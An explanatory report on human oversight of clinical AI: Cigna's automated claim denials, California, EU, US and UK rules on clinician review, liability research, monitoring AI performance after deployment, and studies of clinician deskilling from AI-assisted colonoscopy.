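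Cost explains why nobody looked at the claims. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, often as much as the test itself. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on the doctor not doing one.

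### What appeals show about denials

Similar disputes surround other systems for coverage decisions, including nH Predict at the insurer UnitedHealth and Medicare's WISeR model. The share of appeals that patients win can be a misleading measure of how often the denials are wrong.

That share can overstate the error rate among all denials, because the patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% appealed and nine in ten of them won, 4.5% of all denials would be overturned, and the 95% that nobody appealed would remain untested. The true error rate could be far below 90% but still well above 4.5%.

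### Turning a signature into a review

The Cigna doctors, the Kenyan clinical officers and the physicians who reviewed AMIE's drafts all had final authority over a computer's output. Whether that protected patients depended on how much time the reviewers had, what information they could see and what happened if they disagreed with the computer.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. An article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reports that Cigna set a target of four minutes for each request to approve care in advance, and that its doctors complained they could not do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100, which is nearly 60 doctors working on nothing else for two months. An insurer or hospital that promises human review can make the same calculation in advance,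 because staff who don't have enough hours will sign without reading.

More time doesn't help if the reviewer has only the software's version of the case. Van Terheyden's claim succeeded when somebody read his medical record. AMIE's reviewers could read the whole conversation, which let them catch details the AI had got wrong. But they had no quick way to ask the patient about something it had left out. The reviewer needs the original record and a way to fill gaps in it.

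The reviewing clinician also has to be able to refuse without being penalized. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened files would have fallen behind on such a scorecard, whatever she found in them. The design of the review process can also create pressure to approve. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation and a phone call, tired people will approve more drafts. A manager can test for these pressures by asking what happened the last time somebody said no, and whether the decision changed.

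An insurer can still save time by treating approvals and denials differently. If software wrongly approves a $350 test, the only loss is the insurer's $350. The insurer can let the software pay matching claims at once, as Cigna says it intended, and have its doctors review only the claims it may refuse. Reviewing a small claim will often cost more than the test itself, and then the insurer would do better to pay.

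## Meeting the legal duty of human oversight and settling who is liable

Most laws on medical AI require a hospital to keep a clinician in charge, but few require the clinician to examine every case. A hospital therefore has to read the wording closely before deciding how much work AI may do. The wording also affects who pays when a patient is harmed, although ordinary negligence law still mostly decides this.

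### California's new duty

California has one of the newest and most specific laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care.

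The broad definition of such a system includes AI whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It covers software that marks mammograms, and it probably covers triage software too, because the order of the queue affects when patients get treatment. A hospital that lets AI reorder its scans should make sure a radiologist can still open a different scan first.

AB 1979 also bars these organisations from using AI either to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people or to direct unlicensed staff in such work.

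The exemptions cover routine administration, such as booking appointments, processing payments, sending reminders and telling patients that their records have changed. Trainees may use AI in a supervised course. Documents are exempt only if writing them takes no professional judgement, so an AI-drafted radiology report would not qualify.

The law requires hospitals to protect a provider's ability to use her judgement, but it does not require her to use it in every case. Several summaries make the law sound stronger than this. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes it under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", and the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase.

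### How the bill changed

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the 23 April version and earlier versions, which would have required more.

| Version | What a hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Before April | Not use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
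| Enacted | Take reasonable steps so that a provider retains the ability to exercise independent judgement, and not let AI independently perform licensed work |

The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show how legislators weakened the April wording. They first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", then changed "ensure" to "take reasonable steps to ensure" and removed the rule about decisions based solely on AI. The ban on AI working independently appears in later summaries, so the bill came to do less to prevent careless approval but more to prevent clinicians from being left out altogether.

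Legislators also removed a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation that was in the April version, so the enacted section sets no fine. State medical boards can discipline physicians who violate it, and a licensing board can ask a court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence.

The Medical Board quotes Mia Bonta, who introduced the bill, citing an experiment in which biased AI made clinicians less accurate. But the enacted text doesn't mention automation bias, and a clinician who has every opportunity to disagree with AI can still be misled by it.

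### Approving AI recommendations in batches

Suppose an AI recommends treatment changes for 60 patients, and a physician approves all of them with one click after reading only the AI's list. Under the April wording, the hospital would probably have broken the law, because the physician based each decision solely on AI output.

Under the enacted wording, the hospital can argue in its defence that the physician retained her ability to judge, because she could have opened any record and refused any recommendation. This defence is weaker if the hospital allowed her ten minutes for the whole list, which is ten seconds per patient, or penalised her for refusals. The law sets no minimum time, and nobody yet knows what a medical board or court will consider reasonable steps.

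A regulator could also argue that the ban applies if the physician looked at nothing before clicking, because her click was then a formality and the AI performed the work independently. That reading is plausible, but a hospital could reply that a licensed person made the decision, even if she made it badly.

AB 1979 does not reduce the physician's own duties. The Medical Board of California says that physicians must use the skill and care of other reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. Before prescribing, they also need an appropriate examination and a medical reason. They don't have to see the patient in person or in real time, so reviewing AI recommendations later is lawful if the review is adequate. A physician who approves 60 prescriptions without reading them could therefore break the rules of her profession even if her hospital has complied with AB 1979.

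To be safe, a hospital should plan as if the April wording had been kept. The physician would decide on each patient separately, with time to open the record. At two minutes each, the 60 recommendations would take two hours. A hospital that can't provide that time probably can't claim to have preserved the physician's judgement.

### Letting AI clear normal mammograms

The second case is easier to judge. In it, software clears the women with the lowest cancer scores, and no radiologist opens their mammograms. The Medical Board states that in California only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, which includes diagnosis. Deciding that a mammogram shows no sign of cancer is almost certainly diagnosis, so the software would be independently performing licensed work, and the hospital would be breaking the law.

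This limits what a California hospital can save. In the earlier worked example, letting AI close 30% of X-rays saved twice as many hours as AI drafts did. The hospital could still use the drafts if a radiologist actually reads the images, but it could not lawfully let AI close cases, however low the software's error rate.

AB 1979 is less clear about autonomous systems that the FDA has already authorised, such as those for diabetic eye disease. It makes no exception for them and doesn't list the functions that require a licence, so its effect on them depends on whether issuing a screening result counts as a diagnosis under other state law. A clinic that uses such a system should get legal advice before January, or have a clinician confirm the results until the law is clear.

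### Bias and the information a hospital can demand

Newsom also signed Senate Bill 503, which takes effect on the same day. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support that carries a foreseeable risk of biased impacts, including worse access, care or outcomes for people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers must try to reduce the risk, and hospitals must monitor these systems regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce it.

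For a system with such a risk, the developer must give the hospital documents describing the training data, how well it represents different groups, how the developer tested the system and how the hospital should monitor it. The developer must provide these on request, and by the first sale at the latest. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* expects hospitals to welcome this, because developers are generally unwilling to share this information.

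Besides helping a hospital address bias, the documents would give its radiologists test results they could use to judge how far to trust the software. But complying with SB 503 is no defence against a discrimination claim, so the hospital would need to do more than keep the documents on file.

### Protection for clinicians who override AI

Newsom vetoed a third bill, AB 2575, which addressed clinicians' disagreements with the software. The June version in LegiScan's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding AI or relying on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

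The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The June text was narrower than that, since it still required workers to meet the standard of care. But if a nurse overrides an alert and the patient dies, it may be hard to tell whether the hospital is punishing the nurse for the override or for poor care. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom called the "solely based on" test impractical and said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to apply it.

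AB 2575 would also have removed a defence in lawsuits. Suppose AI misses a clot, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient sues the software company. The company can argue that the radiologist's failure to override the AI was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the harm. If a jury awards $1 million and considers the company 40% responsible, its share is $400,000, but it owes nothing if this defence succeeds.

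The bill would have blocked that defence but still let the company argue that the radiologist shared the blame. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom's veto message did not discuss this provision. Because the bill was vetoed, companies can still try the defence. A court may reject it, since a company that sells software for radiologists to check can easily foresee that they will sometimes miss its errors. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) notes that state law already stops defendants from claiming that AI caused the harm autonomously.

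Another new law, SB 947, may give clinicians some protection. From July 2027, it will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone, according to Holland & Knight. A hospital that automatically scores radiologists on how often they reject AI results would need other evidence before punishing one. The law wouldn't protect a radiologist whose manager reviewed a case and disagreed with her.

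### Stricter rules for insurers

California has stricter rules when an insurer wants to refuse care. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2025.

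Unlike AB 1979, SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signs a batch of medical-necessity denials without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with PxDx, would not meet that standard. Insurers must also give the treating provider the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for a denial, and state regulators can inspect the software. But SB 1120 sets no minimum reading time either, and an insurer might argue that some denials only apply the policy's terms and involve no judgement about medical necessity.

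The stricter rule for denials makes sense because an insurer saves money when it wrongly denies care, while a hospital usually loses money over a wrong diagnosis. In California, an insurer's staff may still approve care without a physician. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that several other states prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, and that others protect providers' independent judgement.

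### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the design of the software as well as its use. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. This includes most software that reads scans. Article 14 sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems need.

Its first paragraph requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under the third, the amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

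The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the Act.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | Example in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Knowing that the software performs worse on one type of scanner |
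| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Seeing how often she accepted wrong results in hidden test cases |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 10 does not mean a 100% chance of cancer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Recalling a woman whom the software would have cleared |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system | Switching off automatic sorting after a software fault |

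Unlike AB 1979, the Act mentions automation bias. But it only requires makers to enable people to stay aware of the bias, which a maker could do with a paragraph in the manual. The experiments with radiologists suggest that awareness doesn't prevent the bias, so a hospital that wants its radiologists to catch more AI errors will have to do more than this clause requires.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European legislators could have required a human check of every medical case too but did not, so Article 14 appears to allow AI to read medical images on its own, provided that people can monitor and stop it.

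Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor without the authority to switch the software off would not qualify.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may be a greater obstacle to autonomous reading. It already restricts decisions made without human involvement that significantly affect a person, with extra conditions for health data. A programme would probably need women's explicit consent, or a specific law that allows it, to let AI clear them unaided.

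### When the EU duties begin

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to a list of specific uses, which includes triaging emergency patients, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. A hospital therefore has to check which date applies to each of its tools.

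In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger change, which would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, would then no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could later write similar requirements into the medical device rules. If legislators adopt the proposal, a hospital might never have to meet Article 14 for its radiology software. Waiting for the outcome would still be unwise, because the medical device rules already require makers to control the risks of their products, and doctors can already be found negligent.

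### American rules on devices and mammograms

In the United States, the FDA doesn't review all clinical software. Under a 2016 law, decision support escapes review as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions rather than advising patients directly.
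4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans fails the first condition, so it needs FDA authorisation even if a radiologist checks every result. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third. Software that gives doctors written advice can meet all four if it shows which facts and guidelines support its recommendations.

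The FDA relaxed its interpretation in its January 2026 guidance. It had expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition has the same weakness as AB 1979, in that a doctor who can check the basis for a recommendation may not do so. Language models make this worse because they can cite a real guideline that doesn't support their recommendation, and a doctor who sees the citation may assume it does. The FDA may never have reviewed exempt software, so hospitals should test it at least as carefully as authorised software.

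Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a licensed physician with special training to interpret mammograms, and the report must name the physician. To stay qualified, the physician has to interpret 960 mammogram examinations every two years. An American hospital therefore can't let AI clear mammograms alone, even in a state with no law like AB 1979. FDA authorisation of the software would not by itself change this.

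If the law changed to let AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, some radiologists could read too few to stay qualified, which requires 960 examinations in two years. In the UCLA study, AI could have cleared 58% of women. At that rate, a radiologist who now reads 2,000 mammograms in two years would read about 840.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, under rules that predate Brexit. Makers of some lower-risk software can still certify it themselves, but the MHRA plans to require outside assessment for more of it.

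The rules on medical radiation may matter more to a radiology department. They require a hospital to record a clinical evaluation of every X-ray or CT exposure, and they assign the tasks involved to trained people. A British hospital therefore probably could not let software report chest X-rays with no human involved. The rules don't apply to MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules, with recommendations due in 2026. One of its questions is how to divide responsibility between makers, hospitals and clinicians. Until the rules change, British hospitals have to settle much of this in their contracts and policies.

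### Who answers for a mistake

A patient who sues a radiologist for negligence generally has to prove that the radiologist's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused harm. Using AI doesn't change that test. If the AI misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the court considers whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. Relying on the AI's result is a poor defence if the tumour was obvious.

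If the AI marked the tumour and she dismissed the mark, the test is the same, but the patient has better evidence because his lawyer can show the jury an image with the cancer circled. The jury sees only this correct mark, though it may have been one of hundreds that month, most of them false alarms.

The hospital may also be liable. It is usually legally responsible for its employees' negligence, and in the UK the National Health Service generally pays such claims rather than the individual doctor. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by ignoring reports that the software was failing or giving radiologists too little time to check the results. Many American radiologists work for independent groups, so a patient may have to sue the group and the hospital separately.

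The patient might instead sue the maker for selling a defective product. This is difficult in the United States, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. It will get easier in the EU, where a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. Member states have to apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

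### What mock jurors decided

Few cases about radiology AI have reached a jury, so researchers have used hypothetical ones. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Versions of the case differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

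| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after rejecting a correct AI result. Agreeing with a wrong result gave little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

Fewer participants blamed the radiologist for rejecting a positive result from the AI when they were told that half of its positive results were false alarms, although the effect was clear only for the brain bleed. A hospital that measures its software's false-alarm rate may therefore help its radiologists in court as well as when they read scans.

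In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI found. About three-quarters blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, but only about half blamed one who had read it both before and after seeing that result. Having radiologists read scans before they see the AI's result and again afterwards may therefore also protect them in court.

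These experiments show how people react to a short written story. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, discuss the case and receive instructions from a judge, and most claims never reach a jury. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

### How fear of liability may change overrides

The results give radiologists a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when they doubt them. The experiments covered only missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. But patients probably sue less often over an unnecessary test than over a missed cancer.

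Fear of lawsuits could lead radiologists to recall many more women. In the MASAI trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk group, which was meant to be the top 1%. That is about 39 of the 100 highest-risk women in every 10,000 screened. If radiologists recalled the other 61 as well, total recalls would rise from about 209 to 270, or by 29%. Some of those 61 might have cancer, but most would not.

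The risk of a lawsuit may have the opposite effect when the AI result is negative. Agreeing with a wrong AI result gives a radiologist little legal protection, so she has a reason to keep searching scans that the software marks as normal. That would counteract automation bias, but only if she thinks about liability while she reads, which is unlikely on the hundredth normal scan of the day.

A hospital can reduce the pressure to accept every alert by having radiologists record a short reason when they reject a serious finding, such as "old scar, unchanged since 2023". A court can then weigh that reason against the AI's mark. In the American pulmonary embolism data, radiologists rejected about 17 alerts per 1,000 scans, so one-minute notes would take about 17 minutes per 1,000 scans. But even 30-second notes on every disagreement in LungIMPACT would have taken 235 hours. The hospital should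 require notes only for findings that could seriously harm the patient if the AI turned out to be right.

The hospital should also agree with the software's maker on how to divide the cost of claims before signing a contract. A maker that advertises a very low miss rate could agree to pay part of any claim that arises when the software performs worse than promised. If it refuses, the hospital should add the expected cost of those claims to the price of the licence.

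## Checking the AI and the clinicians after it goes into use

Tests before purchase show how AI performs on past patients and the scanners in use at the time. Patients and scanners will change, and radiologists may work differently once they are used to the software, so a hospital has to keep measuring performance after AI goes into use. It has to measure the software and the radiologists separately, because a careful radiologist can correct the software's mistakes for months before anyone notices that it is failing.

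### When the AI's performance shifts

AI that reads images is trained on images from particular machines. A new scanner, or an update to an old one, can slightly change an image's sharpness or contrast. A radiologist may hardly notice the difference, but it can change the AI's scores a lot.

*Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance in breast cancer screening* (De Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI system on three years of mammograms from one British region. The AI would have recalled nearly half of the women at the manufacturer's threshold and 13% at a locally chosen one. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, its recall rate roughly tripled, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

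A jump that large is hard to miss. In a programme that gives a second reader to the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms, it would raise the number of readings per 100,000 women from 110,000 to 130,000. A drop in scores after an upgrade would be more dangerous, because fewer mammograms would get a second reader and staff might welcome the lighter workload without questioning it.

Software can also perform poorly without anyone noticing, even when it has not been upgraded. Sánchez describes software that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed its poor performance before independent researchers tested it and found an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the software gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

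A change in a hospital's patients can make sound AI software look faulty. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 10% of patients have the disease, two-thirds of its alerts are correct. If the hospital starts scanning healthier people and only 2% have the disease, about a quarter are correct, even though the software works as before. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), a guide for hospital administrators, notes that diseases are often rarer among a hospital's own patients than in the data the FDA reviewed.

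Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, propose monitoring the quality of incoming images, the spread of the AI's results, and how often radiologists agree with them. They have tested this only in a simulation. Its advantage is speed. Detecting a fall in agreement from 95% to 92% takes about 1,060 X-rays from before the change and 1,060 from after it, and a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year collects 1,060 in about four days.

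The hospital should break these figures down by scanner. If one scanner takes a tenth of the X-rays and the AI's sensitivity on it drops from 90% to 60%, the overall figure falls only to 87%. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* suggests that each hospital keep a performance profile for every AI tool, split by scanner, imaging protocol and type of patient. It compares these profiles to the local tables doctors use to see which antibiotics still work on their hospital's bacteria.

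Rerunning the AI on a stored set of X-rays helps find the cause of a shift in its results. Most image-reading software gives the same result every time it analyses the same image, so if results on the stored set change, somebody has changed the software. If they stay the same while results on new patients change, the cause is probably the scanner or the patients.

### Reading the override rate

Most hospitals can easily count how often their radiologists override the AI, but the count combines several things:

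> Override rate = (share of AI results that are wrong × share of these the radiologist rejects) + (share that are right × share of these she rejects)

In the pulmonary embolism data, the rate fell as radiologists got used to the tool, and it was unclear whether they had learned or become less careful. A rate that is very low from the start is just as ambiguous. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that radiologists never reject a correct result.

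| For every 1,000 scans | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong results that radiologists override | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong results that reach the report | 2 | 42 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A hospital can have a low override rate because its software is good and its attentive radiologists find little to correct, or because its software is poor and its radiologists miss most of the mistakes. A manager who sees only the override rate would have no reason to worry in either case.

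The override rate is more useful for comparing radiologists who read similar scans with the same software. If colleagues average eight overrides per 1,000 scans and one radiologist makes one or none, chance alone would produce a count that low only about 0.3% of the time. She may be careless, or she may read fewer difficult cases, so the department should look at her scans before drawing a conclusion.

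Reading time is a more useful warning if the department records it separately for scans the AI labels normal and scans it flags. A radiologist who speeds up only on the scans labeled normal has evidently started to rely on the AI's result. However, neither her speed nor her override rate can show how many of the AI's mistakes she still catches.

### How slowly harm appears

The most direct test is to count the cancers that a programme misses, but this takes years. Suppose a breast screening programme's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% after it introduces AI. The usual formula for the number of cancers needed in each period is

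> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* is the old sensitivity and *p₂* the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With 0.8 and 0.7, the answer is about 290 cancers before the change and 290 after it.

If 8 women in every 1,000 have cancer, counting interval cancers, a programme must screen about 36,000 women in each period to include 290 cancers (nearly 37,000 by a slightly more exact formula). A programme that screens 20,000 women a year needs 1.8 years to screen that many, and then up to two more years for the interval cancers to be diagnosed. By then it will have screened about 76,000 women at the lower sensitivity and missed about 61 cancers that it would have found before sensitivity fell.

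There are simpler checks, but they have drawbacks. Comparing the programme with a fixed benchmark of 80% takes only about 137 cancers, because there is no earlier period to measure. But if the women in the programme differ from those used to set the benchmark, that difference will look like a failure of the AI. Counting only the cancers found at screening avoids the two-year wait. But that number would fall only from 6.4 to 5.6 per 1,000 women, and reliably detecting so small a change takes about 146,000 women in each period, or seven years of screening.

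### Blind re-reading and hidden test cases

One way for hospitals to get an answer sooner is *blind re-reading*, which means re-reading a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If the two hospitals in the table each re-read 300 scans, the first would probably find one remaining error or none, and the second about 13. At two minutes a scan, this would take each hospital ten hours.

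Re-reading works less well for cancer screening, where nearly every sampled mammogram is normal. Hidden test cases with wrong AI results avoid this problem because every one can show cancer. Ten radiologists would reach 290 test mammograms by reading 29 each. If they did this over a year, the programme would detect a fall from 80% to 70% in that year instead of in nearly four, provided it had run the same number of tests in an earlier year.

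The test results will probably overstate how well radiologists detect cancer. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees about 16 with cancer, so adding 29 test cases would nearly triple that number, and radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common. The test cases also come only from cancers that somebody eventually found, so they exclude the kind that everybody overlooks. Because the programme itself attaches the AI's result to each test case, the tests measure the radiologists and can't show whether a new scanner has made the software less accurate.

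Unlike the override rate, test cases can measure what clinicians do when the AI is known to be wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainees chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast cases when the AI's estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 for the correct estimates and 2 for the wrong ones, so they had noticed a problem but still made more mistakes.

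### The Polish colonoscopy study

Checks like these assume that the radiologist could do the task properly if she paid attention. After years of relying on AI, she may no longer be able to, and then she can't supervise the AI either.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks likely growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

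Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

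The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the freed places to patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the colon.

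The patients changed too. They were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but this can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of patients.

Some of the fall may also be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. It's hard to see why AI would damage the women's skills so much more than the men's, but a group that had an unusually good autumn could easily return to the average.

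The doctors also did not clearly miss more advanced adenomas, the dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The study is good evidence that detection fell at these centres, but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall.

It also raises a problem for trials of AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI arrived. In the later months, they found them in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. AI appears to help when only the later figures are compared, even though detection with AI was no better than before it arrived. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. A hospital should therefore measure unaided performance before it switches AI on, because it can't recover that figure later.

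### Later studies of lost skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

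| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got clearly worse or better after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out some loss of skill, but it makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one less likely.

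The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be closer to a habit of looking less hard than to a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

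A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had AI in half of its rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, but their detection rate without it didn't decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) adds that the better of the 53 doctors kept improving. However, doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide any loss of skill from using AI.

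Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design that would separate these explanations. It randomly assigns clinicians to start using AI at different times and others to stop at different times, while some always have it and some never do. Researchers can then estimate the *skilling effect*:

> Skilling effect = performance without AI after a period of using it − performance at the same time by clinicians who have never used it

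The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. The pause in screening would have affected those doctors too, so comparing the two groups would have cancelled out the effect of the pause.

The same design splits AI's overall effect into an immediate effect, on the first day, and a *habituation* effect, from getting used to it. If AI raises clinicians' accuracy by four points at first but habituation later lowers it by six, they end up two points less accurate than they would have been without AI. A one-day experiment would measure only the gain. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools accounted for repeated exposure. Their method requires the AI to stay the same throughout, so a hospital would have to postpone software updates or analyse each version separately.

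### Trainees and the fear of losing skill

Doctors worry more about medical students and residents losing skills than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of the 1,163 physicians who answered the question had at least mild concern about skill loss. 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, while only 28% were as concerned about themselves. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were worried about their own skills. These figures measure worry rather than actual loss of skill.

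The worry about trainees is reasonable, because someone who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) calls this "never-skilling". An editorial covered in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until somebody takes it away.

The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring on this point. The less experienced doctors did much better with AI, and afterwards were at least no worse than before. But they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. An average of nearly a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, and trainees would normally improve in that time, so an AI tool that slowed their learning could have produced the same result.

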